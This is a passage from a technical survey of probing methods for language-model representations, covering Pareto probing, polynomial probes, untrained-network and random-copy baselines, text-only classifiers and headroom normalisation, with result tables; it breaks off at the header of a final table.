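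Their experiment did not test the derivation directly either. The derivation applies when both criteria use cross-entropy, but each of the three correlations they report compares a criterion measured in accuracy with one measured in cross-entropy. The results do give modest practical guidance, since both criteria generally favoured smaller probes and slight weight decay, and neither improved much after about four passes through the training data.

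### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue that researchers should not choose probes for accuracy or simplicity alone. Choosing only for accuracy amounts to building the best possible tagger, and the result would describe the sentence rather than its representation. Choosing only for simplicity favours representations that do little more than identify the word, because a very simple probe can't use much else and a word's identity is usually enough to guess its tag. In English, a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag was right 86% of the time.

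They therefore train many probes and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For example, a probe that scores 95% at complexity 10 is not optimal if another scores 96% at complexity 8. The optimal probes form a frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. To compare representations with a single number, they compute the hypervolume, which here is the area under the frontier. They recommend reporting this number only alongside the curves.

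They measure complexity in four ways. For linear probes they use the rank of the weight matrix W or its nuclear norm, which they control by minimising

−Σ log p(tag_i | h_i) + λ‖W‖_*

where ‖W‖_* is the nuclear norm and λ sets its importance. For MLPs they shuffle the labels across all the words in the training set and measure the probe's accuracy on that same training set. The fourth measure shuffles the words as well. These two measures reveal a probe's capacity, unlike the usual shuffled-label control, because the researchers test it on the examples it memorised.

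They trained 100 linear probes and 50 MLPs for each representation and task in five languages. The representations included BERT, fastText and a one-hot baseline that encodes only the word's identity. When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, the simplest probes did best with the one-hot baseline in every language. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either fastText or the one-hot baseline beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity.

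The one-hot baseline may have had an unfair advantage in this comparison. Training adjusted its word vectors along with the probe, but the penalty applied only to W. If the vectors become ten times larger and W ten times smaller, the predictions stay the same while the nuclear norm falls by 90%. The BERT and fastText vectors were fixed, so their probes could not reduce the penalty this way.

On parts of speech, the ranking of BERT and fastText also depended on the measure of complexity in three of the five languages. In Marathi, for example, BERT had the larger hypervolume under the nuclear norm (0.80 to 0.78), but fastText had the larger one under shuffled labels (0.57 to 0.50). BERT led in English and fastText in Turkish whether complexity was measured by nuclear norm, rank or shuffled labels.

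### What changed on a harder task

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that tagging words and labelling dependency links are too easy to be informative, and propose predicting the whole dependency tree instead. Their parser passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for the word as a head and one for the word as a dependent, and scores every pair of words with a bilinear function. They removed the recurrent network that such parsers normally include, so that information about context had to come from the representation. The table gives the hypervolumes under shuffled labels.

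| Language | Tags, BERT | Tags, fastText | Link labels, BERT | Link labels, fastText | Trees, BERT | Trees, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

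BERT led on trees in every language except Marathi, which has by far the smallest treebank. In Basque, English and Finnish its lead was much larger than on the easier tasks.

Difficulty may not explain the difference. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, fastText gives all three occurrences of *the* the same vector, so the parser cannot tell which of them belongs to *keys*, however complex its MLPs are. Random labels are also hard to learn, but they would not favour BERT. Predicting trees is informative because it requires information about the rest of the sentence.

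### When two models have the same outputs

Another weakness of the nuclear norm is that rescaling the vectors changes it, even though a linear probe can still make exactly the same predictions. Lee and Kondor avoid this by requiring that changes of coordinates leave the probe family unchanged. They justify this requirement with a theorem about two models with identical outputs.

Let h(x) and h′(x) be the two models' final-layer vectors for an input x, each with d coordinates. Let U and U′ be the matrices that turn these vectors into a score for each word in the vocabulary. If the scores agree on every input, then

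U′h′(x) = U h(x)

The theorem assumes that both matrices have rank d and that the vectors h(x) span the whole d-dimensional space. Because U′ has rank d, some matrix L satisfies LU′ = I. Multiplying both sides by L gives

h′(x) = LU h(x) = M h(x)

so one matrix M converts every vector of the first model into the corresponding vector of the second. M must also be invertible. Since the vectors h(x) span the space, U = U′M, and U could not have rank d if M lost a dimension. If the models add a bias to each score, the vectors may also differ by a constant shift b:

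h′(x) = M h(x) + b

This is an affine map. A similar result holds when only the models' probabilities agree, under a slightly stronger assumption about the rows of U.

The theorem requires the two models' final vectors to have the same number of coordinates. Separately trained models will not have exactly the same outputs, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the root-mean-square difference between the score vectors is at most ε, a linear map can match the hidden vectors to within ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of U′. The guarantee is weak when σ is small, because the model's outputs then barely depend on some direction in the vectors.

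The proof relies on the final layer's outputs being a linear function of its vectors. Vectors in earlier layers pass through non-linear attention and feed-forward sublayers, so identical outputs need not imply an affine relation between vectors in those layers. Even so, Lee and Kondor took the vectors for most of their Pythia experiments from the middle layer.

### Why only polynomials remain

Lee and Kondor require that if a probe f is in the family, f(Mx + b) is too. Their simplicity requirement is that the family is a finite-dimensional linear space, which means it consists of all weighted sums of some finite list of continuous functions. The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree, and the family that contains only the zero function. Linear probes are the polynomials up to degree 1.

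Functions of a single number show why. Suppose the family contains x². Shifting it by 1 gives x² + 2x + 1, and subtracting x² leaves 2x + 1. Shifting 2x + 1 by 1 and subtracting the original leaves the constant 2. The family therefore contains x², x and 1, and so every quadratic. If the family contains eˣ instead, shifting only multiplies it by a constant, but stretching it gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite list of functions can generate all of these. No finite list is enough for ReLU(x) either, because each shift puts the bend in a different place.

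A finite-dimensional family can still have millions of parameters. A polynomial of degree 2 in 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. On Pythia-70m, with 512 coordinates, a full quadratic probe that distinguished singular from plural took 44 minutes to train and reached 91.7% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while a linear probe took 38 seconds and reached 91.9%. At 768 coordinates, Lee and Kondor could not train the quadratic probe because it required too much computation.

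The theorem doesn't specify which degree to use, but researchers can investigate this by experiment. Lee and Kondor gave Pythia models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained linear probes to read the three truth values. They then looked for the lowest degree at which a polynomial of the probes' scores could predict a combination of these values. Degree 1 was enough for "all three are true", but XOR of two values needed degree 2. Predicting whether an odd number of the three were true needed degree 3. AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, was at most 0.68 with degree 2 and at least 0.999 with degree 3. The required degree was the same at all the layers they tested in two models.

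### Agreement as a test of degree 2

The agreement experiment applied the same idea to real grammar. Its best quadratic probe computes

f(s) = α(u·s + u₀)(v·s + v₀) + w·s + w₀

where s holds the 60 scores from linear probes on the subject and the verb, and the other symbols are learned. With only one product, it has rank 1 and 184 weights, whereas a full quadratic probe on the same scores has 1,891 weights. The table gives the AUROC for whether the subject and verb match in number.

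| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank 1 | Rank 1 minus linear, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The product helped almost as much, by 16.3 to 18.9 points, on a harder task that combined agreement with the verb's tense. Probes trained directly on the full vectors of both words did 20 to 32 points worse than the rank-1 probe on agreement, even though one of them was bilinear and could in principle have multiplied a number feature of the subject by one of the verb. The two-stage design helped because Lee and Kondor had already trained 30 linear probes on labels for grammatical number and other properties. A full measure of the rank-1 probe's complexity would include those probes.

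Lee and Kondor always took the subject from one sentence and the verb from another, to stop the probes from using similarities within a sentence. Pythia never processed the two words together, so the probe itself must have computed whether they matched. The experiment shows that each word's grammatical number is accessible and that a product can combine the two values, but not that Pythia represents agreement.

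The theorem also does not cover the winning probe. The sum of two rank-1 probes generally has rank 2, so rank-1 probes fail the simplicity requirement, as do MLPs of a fixed width. Lee and Kondor justify the rank limit by showing that a change of coordinates preserves it, once the probe may include constant and linear terms. But a change of coordinates also preserves an MLP's width, so this argument supports small MLPs as much as rank-1 probes.

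### The choices that remain

Each approach settles some of the choices a researcher would otherwise make by hand, but none settles all of them.

| Approach | What counts as complexity | What the researcher still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Variational code | Bits needed for the weights | Architecture, prior and form of the weight distributions |
| Online code | Extra bits spent while the probe is learning | Architecture, training procedure and blocks |
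| Pareto probing | Rank, nuclear norm or ability to memorise shuffled labels | Measure of complexity, probes to plot and upper limit on complexity |
| Polynomial probes | Degree | Degree, any limit on rank and the inputs to the polynomial |

These measures also differ in how they treat scale. Suppose a layer encodes number in a direction along which the vectors hardly vary. A linear probe can compensate with large weights, so Lee and Kondor's approach treats this layer just like one that encodes number prominently. The nuclear norm and a codelength with a Gaussian prior would both count the large weights as complexity. Whether they should depends on what the researcher means by "accessible". Scale is irrelevant if the question is whether any weighted sum can recover the property, but it may matter a great deal if the question is whether a later part of the network could easily pick the property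 out from everything else in the vector.

The online code is probably the most practical of these methods for comparing layers of one model. It works with an ordinary probe and training procedure, and researchers can check whether the order of the layers changes with other probe architectures and data blocks. In Voita and Titov's tagging experiment, layer 1 of ELMo had a shorter code than layer 2 in all ten settings, under both codes.

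## What should a probe's score be compared with?

Voita and Titov compared two layers of one network. A claim about a single layer needs some other comparison, and each baseline rules out a different explanation of the probe's score.

The simplest baseline always guesses the most common label. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examines a coreference test set in which 78.33% of the pairs of expressions do not refer to the same thing, so a probe that always answers "no" is 78.33% accurate. A stronger baseline gives each word the label that word has most often, which for English parts of speech is right about 90% of the time.

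A probe on layer 0 can do more than this lookup table, because the language model has learned to give similar words similar embeddings, which helps the probe with words it has not seen in training. Subtracting the score at layer 0 removes everything the probe can learn from the word alone, including what the language model learned about that word. Vectors from a separate model such as fastText serve the same purpose, but the difference in scores then also reflects how that model was trained.

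If a probe scores higher on a later layer than on layer 0, the difference must come from the layers after layer 0. It may not come from their training, because a network with random weights also combines information from different words. The table compares the usual baselines.

| Baseline | What it accounts for | What could still explain a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest label | Uneven label frequencies | Anything about the word or its context |
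| Commonest label for each word | Words memorised from the probe's training data | Similarities between words, and context |
| Trained layer 0 | Everything the probe can read from the word's embedding | Any mixing of words, trained or random |
| Fully untrained network | Random mixing of arbitrary word vectors | Trained embeddings or trained layers |
| Trained embeddings, untrained layers | Trained embeddings and random mixing | Trained layers |

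### Why an untrained network scores well

Multiplying vectors by a random matrix does little to hide which word they came from. Let R be a random matrix with m rows, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/m. For any two vectors x and y,

E‖Rx − Ry‖² = ‖x − y‖²

because each of the m coordinates of R(x − y) has an average square of ‖x − y‖²/m. If the entries are Gaussian and m is 768, the squared distance typically lands within about 5% of this average. Words that were far apart stay far apart, and a probe can still separate them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searches for interpretable features among a model's raw coordinates, gives this kind of explanation for scores of 0.60 to 0.68 on untrained models, where 0.5 is chance. Trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84.

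Random weights also bring in other words. In a recurrent network, the state at each word depends on the state before it, so recent words leave traces. In an untrained transformer that reads both sides, the attention scores usually start close to zero, which makes the attention weights nearly equal. The first self-attention sublayer then computes roughly

a_i ≈ x_i + (1/N) Σ_j V x_j

where V is a random matrix. The residual stream keeps the word's own vector and adds a blurred record of the sentence.

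A random network can even make a property accessible to a linear probe for the first time. In the two-bit example, a linear probe could gain nothing from a and b, whose XOR was the label. Suppose a random hidden unit happens to compute ReLU(a − b), and the network writes the result to a new coordinate. Then

a XOR b = b − a + 2·ReLU(a − b)

and the linear probe gains the whole bit. Any hidden unit without a bias would do, provided its weights on a and b have opposite signs, as half of all random units do. A gain over layer 0 is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute the property.

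### Untrained encoders in 2018

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how well probes perform on untrained recurrent networks, which mix their inputs randomly, and on ones trained on language modelling, translation and two other tasks. Their probes, MLPs with 1,000 hidden units, predicted part-of-speech tags and CCG supertags, which are 1,327 detailed categories that specify how each word can combine with those around it.

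They also repeated the experiment with only 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences. The table gives percentage accuracy for the first layer of an untrained network and the better contextual layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task and probe data | Commonest tag for each word | Untrained | Trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 |
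| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

With all the data, the trained model beat the lookup table by 21.5 points on supertags, and the untrained network beat it by 13.8. The untrained network also tied with a language model that had trained on 63 million sentences but read only from left to right, so seeing the words on both sides apparently helped as much as that training. With 1% of the data, the untrained network scored below the lookup table.

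Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe was memorising which tags went with which combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The untrained networks' vectors preserved the neighbouring words more faithfully, but a probe needed many more examples to predict tags from them. This difference would also show up in a codelength.

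However, reducing the probe's training data does not always favour the contextual layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, compared layers 0 and 6 of BERT on dependency labels and edges. Layer 0 did better with up to 1,024 training examples for labels and 512 for edges, and layer 6 overtook it with more. They suggest that the easiest cues, such as the word *the*, are clearer in layer 0.

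Very small training sets also make the result sensitive to irrelevant details. Kunz and Kuhlmann joined ELMo's layer-0 vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information but matches the width of layer 1. The doubled vector beat layer 1 with up to 2,048 training examples, although the original vector had not. Doubling probably made each training step change the probe's predictions more. Researchers who use small training sets should at least tune the probe separately for each representation.

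### Test items that the probe has seen before

Ray Choudhury and Kalra looked for the same memorising in the test data of 17 edge-probing datasets, in which a probe reads the vectors of one or two words or phrases and predicts a label. Many test items also appeared in the training data. When they removed the test items a probe could have memorised, untrained networks lost more accuracy than pretrained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets.

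The table shows results for MLP probes on BERT and on an untrained copy of it, for four of the datasets. The accuracies before removal are calculated from the relative drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report. In the last task, the probe predicts whether two words are linked.

| Dataset | Items removed (%) | Pretrained, before → after | Untrained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.1 | 97.1 → 84.3 | 82.9 → 48.8 |
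| Names, CoNLL-2003 | 86.9 | 96.9 → 86.6 | 85.0 → 57.3 |
| Dependency labels, English Web Treebank | 38.0 | 86.4 → 80.6 | 58.1 → 42.4 |
| Dependency edges, Penn Treebank | 68.0 | 90.1 → 86.7 | 82.2 → 80.1 |

The gap between the two networks grew from 14 points to 35 on parts of speech and shrank slightly on dependency edges. Several other datasets, such as those for semantic attributes, had so few repeated items that removing the repeats changed almost nothing.

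Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe the removed items as having had only one label in training, but that doesn't quite fit the numbers. A lookup table would tag all such words correctly, yet Zhang and Bowman's lookup table scored only 89.9% on the Penn Treebank, well below 97.1%. The filter apparently removed every item that had appeared in training with its correct label. That leaves new words and known words in a new use, and for the known words a memorised label is wrong. The filtered test is therefore harder for a memorising probe than a test on new words alone would be.

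The wider gap is also weak evidence about the contextual layers, because some of the 35 points may already exist at layer 0, where only the pretrained network has trained embeddings. Testing a network with trained embeddings and untrained layers would have shown how many of the points come from the embeddings.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that codelength may be unnecessary for large datasets. They point out that, for a simple probe with p weights trained on n examples, the number of bits needed to encode the probe approaches (p/2) log n, whatever the representation. But the number of bits needed to encode the labels still depends on the representation. The formula also describes the limit of very large n, and Voita and Titov found big differences in how quickly probes learned at realistic dataset sizes.

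### A hundred random copies

Probe scores vary between random networks, so a single untrained copy gives only one sample of the baseline. Zhang and Bowman tried two copies, whose scores differed by at most 0.2 points with all the probe data but by up to 1.1 points on supertags with 1% of the data. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, the scores of two random copies differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in the worst case.

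*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The null hypothesis is that the probe's score on the trained network could have come from random computation in the same architecture. The researcher makes B randomised copies, trains a new probe on each, and computes

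p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, the trained network's score is another draw from the same distribution as the B copies' scores, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four copies match the trained network, p is 5/101, just under 0.05, and a fifth match would raise it above 0.05.

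The paper applies the test, with 100 copies each time, to linear probes at every layer in three experiments:

| Property | Model and data | What was randomised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT-Base, 1,000 sentences, token vectors averaged | All weights | Every layer beat guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies |
| Part of speech | BERT-Base, 500 sentences | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the random copies |
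| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, averaged over the tokens of each name | Transformer layers only, with trained embeddings kept | The final layers clearly beat the random copies |

(The paper's heading for the last experiment is "Space and Time", but the experiment covers only space.)

The sentiment result is not so surprising, because averaging the vectors of an untrained network gives a rough record of which words a sentence contains, and words such as *terrible* are often enough to identify the sentiment. The result also doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. A test with 1,000 sentences can miss a modest difference, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is available from the tokens and remains after they pass through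 random layers.

Testing each of BERT-Base's 13 sets of vectors (counting layer 0) at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive more than 5% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by 13, to about 0.0038. A p-value that low is impossible with 100 copies and requires at least 259.

In the experiment on places, the trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the end of the stack, while the trained layers caused no such drop. The random-layer baseline therefore gets easier to beat with depth. A trained layer that merely preserved the 0.45 would beat it, even though location was no more accessible there than at layer 0. To claim that the layer added something, a researcher also has to compare it with layer 0, and preferably condition on layer 0, as a later section explains.

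If the experiment had also randomised the embeddings, the comparison would have credited every trained layer with all the geographic information in the trained embeddings. That would be the right comparison for asking whether training mattered at all. The paper also suggests other null models, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the vectors. Rotations are no use for linear probes, because they leave the set of possible linear probes unchanged.

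For models with published checkpoints, a researcher can probe the network that training started from. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Pythia at step 0. The step-0 network is the natural starting point for tracing how a property becomes accessible during training, though it is only one random initialization.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, compared pretrained and untrained versions of four small models on finding the words that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?" In both versions, they froze the transformer layers but let the word embeddings adapt to the task. The pretrained versions scored 36 to 45 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer (100 is perfect), and the untrained ones scored 24 to 26. Because the embeddings could adapt in both versions, the higher scores come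 from the trained layers.

They also expressed the advantage as a share of what training the whole model could achieve:

(F1 frozen − F1 untrained) / (F1 fully trained − F1 untrained)

From the smallest model to the largest, the advantage rose from 12.2 points to 18.6, but the share fell from 0.60 to 0.47 because training the whole model was much more effective at the larger size. A reader who saw only one of these measures would get the trend in the other wrong.

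### When the untrained control stays at chance

Probes on untrained networks score well when the answer depends mostly on a word and its neighbours. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used a task where it doesn't. Each prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order and asks which node lies a given number of steps from a starting node. The model is a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same four layers eight times. Linear probes read the vector just before the answer and predict each node along the way. As the trained model ran, the probes could recover these nodes one after another, although training had never supplied them as labels. On an untrained copy, every probe scored within 0.008 of chance (1/16).

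Sesodia and colleagues infer that the signal comes from the trained weights. But their looped models start with the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward sublayers set to zero. Until training changes those matrices, no information moves between positions and each layer returns its input unchanged. The probes read the vector of a space character. If the untrained copy had these starting weights, that vector was the same for every prompt, and no probe could have beaten chance.

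A better control in the same paper is an ordinary 32-layer transformer that Sesodia and colleagues trained on the task at too high a learning rate. It never solved the task. When the answer lay four steps away, at most the first step became accessible, and only from layer 27 on. The network did move information between positions, so moving information is not enough by itself to make the later nodes accessible.

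### Could the probe be reading only the neighbours?

Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that any of these baselines can show that a representation contains linguistic structure. They propose the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of nearby words. In one experiment, they used probes to identify those words from single BERT vectors, out of 8,282 possible words. At the best layer for each distance, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time, the previous word 51.2%, words two places away 24.2% and words three places away 14.7%. From layer 0, they scored only 6% to 12%.

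A probe that has access to a word's neighbours might work out tags and dependency links for itself. Layer 0 and random word vectors contain no information about the neighbours, so beating them isn't evidence against this possibility. Control tasks test only how well the probe memorises. An untrained network's vectors do contain information about the neighbours, but Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a trained network could hold a more useful compression of the same words. Beating the untrained network would then not be evidence that the trained one encodes syntax.

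Zhang and Bowman's results fit badly with a literal reading of the hypothesis. Their untrained networks were the best at identifying neighbouring words but worse than the language models at tagging, so the probes on the language models must have used something other than the neighbours' identities. Kunz and Kuhlmann could answer that exact identity is too strict a test. They note that a probe that misses the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, which would often be nearly as useful.

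Giving that answer concedes much of the argument. A vector that records "some determiner came before" instead of the exact word already groups words by grammatical category. The more such features the hypothesis includes, the less it differs from the claim that the vector encodes structure, since a sentence's structure is worked out from its words.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested this more directly by probing 25 models for whether a sentence is grammatical, using pairs such as *These dogs like to jump* and *These dogs likes to jump*. Their probe uses a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. Before fitting it, they subtracted from each vector the average for its token, so that the probe could not rely on the word's identity. As a control, they also probed the word just before the two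 sentences diverge in grammaticality, where accuracy stayed within 3 points of that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

Li and Kim found that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were clearly separated, and that probes fitted to one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others. A list of neighbours memorised from sentences about negation should help little with verb agreement. The direction might partly track how unexpected a sentence is, but Li and Kim conclude that other properties, such as plausibility, cannot fully explain it.

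The looped transformer result is also hard to explain by neighbouring words alone, because the words next to the probed position do not reveal the intermediate nodes. Neither result establishes what information a tagging probe on BERT uses. Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend treating representations as collections of features that make a task easier or harder to learn, and these baselines support no stronger conclusion about tagging.

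## How much of the score could come from the text alone?

A researcher can also check whether the probe does better than an ordinary classifier trained on the text itself, without the embeddings or untrained networks of the previous section. The usual choice is a linear classifier on TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) features, which count how often each word occurs in a text and give less weight to words that occur in many texts.

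Comparing a probe with a classifier trained only on the text is a much harder test than comparing it with a probe trained on shuffled labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes a language model for which of ten emotions a description expresses. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, 53 points more than a probe trained on shuffled labels (10.6%) but only nine points more than a TF-IDF classifier that didn't use the model (54.6%). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt's text.

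### Yes-or-no questions in seven languages

Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, applied this test to grammar. They trained classifiers to separate yes-or-no questions from who, what or when questions. The probes were MLPs trained on the average of a sentence's token vectors in Glot500-m, a multilingual relative of BERT. The text classifiers used TF-IDF counts of the same tokens, with either a linear model or XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

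| Language | Token counts, linear | Token counts, XGBoost | Best probe | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90.9 | 97.4 | 85.7 | 2 |
| English | 83.6 | 80.9 | 97.3 | 5 |
| Finnish | 84.5 | 87.2 | 94.5 | 5 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 6 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 64.1 | 82.6 | 10 |
| Korean | 66.3 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 9 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 77.2 | 97.3 | 11 |

A classifier that uses token counts beats the probe's 85.7% on the Arabic questions, where always choosing the more common type would be right about 52% of the time. Arabic has a particle, *hal*, that introduces yes-or-no questions. A classifier can easily find it in the counts, but averaging the token vectors blends it with the rest of the sentence.

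The particle cannot be the whole explanation, because Finnish and Russian also have explicit question markers and the probe won in both. Training may have gone badly in Arabic, where even fine-tuning all of Glot500-m reached only 74.1%. The labels also favoured the text classifiers somewhat. About 30% of the sentences came from treebanks, and Kokot and Poelman labelled these using rules based on particles and question words. The Arabic set has only 1,116 questions, so the gap between the linear classifier and the probe probably amounts to fewer than ten test questions. XGBoost's lead is more than twice as large.

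Results were mixed for measures of sentence structure. The probe had a much lower squared error than token counts on dependency tree depth (0.002 against 0.013), but a higher one on average dependency link length (0.013 against 0.007). Kokot and Poelman report only the best language for each method, so the two figures in each pair may come from different languages.

### Adding a ceiling

Subtracting the text classifier's score tells us how many points the probe gained, but not how many it could have gained. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. Let T be the property, I the whole input, and O a part or summary of the input that the researcher declares in advance. Then

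floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T for someone who knows O, so the floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O. The ceiling is the same for the whole input. The network computes its vectors from the input, so no probe can beat the ceiling. A probe can easily score below the floor, though. It is a floor only for interpretation: a score beneath it is no evidence that the vectors contain anything beyond O. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

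U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's main example on real data uses scGPT, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. These measurements vary partly because cells differ and partly because sequencing captures only a sample of each cell's molecules. The property T depends on both sources of variation. The floor uses only the sequencing depth, which determines how noisy each measurement is, and the ceiling also uses the measurements. Garg estimated both the floor and the ceiling by training several kinds of regressor.

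| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 47% |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |

In the first dataset, the probe recovers (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60), or 57%, of the gap between the two reference points. In the second, it recovers (0.57 − 0.13) / (0.97 − 0.13), or 52%. The raw scores differ by 24 points, almost entirely because sequencing depth alone predicts more in the first dataset. The shares may be slightly low because the scGPT probes used vectors compressed to 64 numbers, while the reference points used all their features.

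### How headroom disappears

Suppose T depends on O and a hidden variable Z, and the rest of the input, X, provides evidence about Z. Garg proves that the headroom can vanish in two ways.

If T hardly depends on Z, the floor rises to the ceiling. Imagine a language in which a particle marks every yes-or-no question and appears nowhere else. A count of the words would then settle the question type, and no analysis of the sentence's structure could add to it. If instead X says little about Z, the ceiling falls to the floor. *The sheep slept* doesn't reveal whether there was one sheep or several, so on a test set of such sentences even a perfect model's vectors could not predict number. The corresponding bounds are

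headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² · MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

Here L(O) is the maximum rate at which T can change with Z, M is the most that T can change over all values of Z, and MI is the mutual information, in nats, between X and Z given O. The first bound goes to zero when T no longer depends on Z, and the second when the evidence no longer identifies Z.

### A falling score on shifted data

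To test the method where the exact answers are known, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of 32 simulated studies of the same effect. Each model receives every study's estimate and sampling variance σ_i². The studies' true effects differ with a variance τ², which the model never receives. The ideal weight for study i is 1/(σ_i² + τ²), so the model has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe predicts the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also uses the estimates.

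Garg then tested the largest model on much noisier studies, in which sampling variance typically made up 71% of a study's total variance, compared with 31% in the original data.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share recovered | 78% | 82% |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling also fell because noisier estimates carry less information about τ². The probe reached about the same share of that lower ceiling, so the drop in raw score doesn't show that the representation broke down on unfamiliar data.

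An unnormalised gain would have been misleading here. Conditional probing, the subject of the next section, measures how much a score rises when the probe receives the representation as well as a baseline. With linear regressors throughout, adding the representation to the sampling variances raised R² by 0.58 on the original data and by 0.31 on the shifted data. But the headroom also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the representation recovered about 95% of it both times.

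The same model recovers 78% or 95% of the headroom on the original data, depending on which ceiling is used. The exact ceiling is 0.82, but a linear regressor on Garg's features of the input reaches only 0.63. Like a raw score, the share of headroom recovered depends on the choice of predictors, and underestimating the ceiling makes the representation look better than it is.

A steady share also doesn't mean that the model coped well with the shift. Its prediction error rose twelvefold, while the error of an ideal predictor that knows τ² rose only about sixfold. Some of this widening gap was unavoidable because τ² had become harder to infer, but Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ².

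### Place names and their spelling

Garg also computed floors for four published sets of probes on language and game models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and works through Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes on the last token's vector to predict where each place is, when each person died or when each work appeared. Garg's floor uses only the name's spelling, represented as counts of every sequence of two to four characters.

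This floor differs from the definition above. The counts nearly always determine the name, so an unlimited reader could learn as much from them as from the whole input, and the headroom under that definition is zero. Garg instead measures how much geography a regressor can learn from spelling with the probe's own training examples. Those examples can't supply a ceiling, because locating an unfamiliar name takes knowledge of the world. Garg therefore sets the ceiling to 1, which can only make a positive share too low. But a better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the share, so all the shares below are approximate.

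| Names | Floor | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
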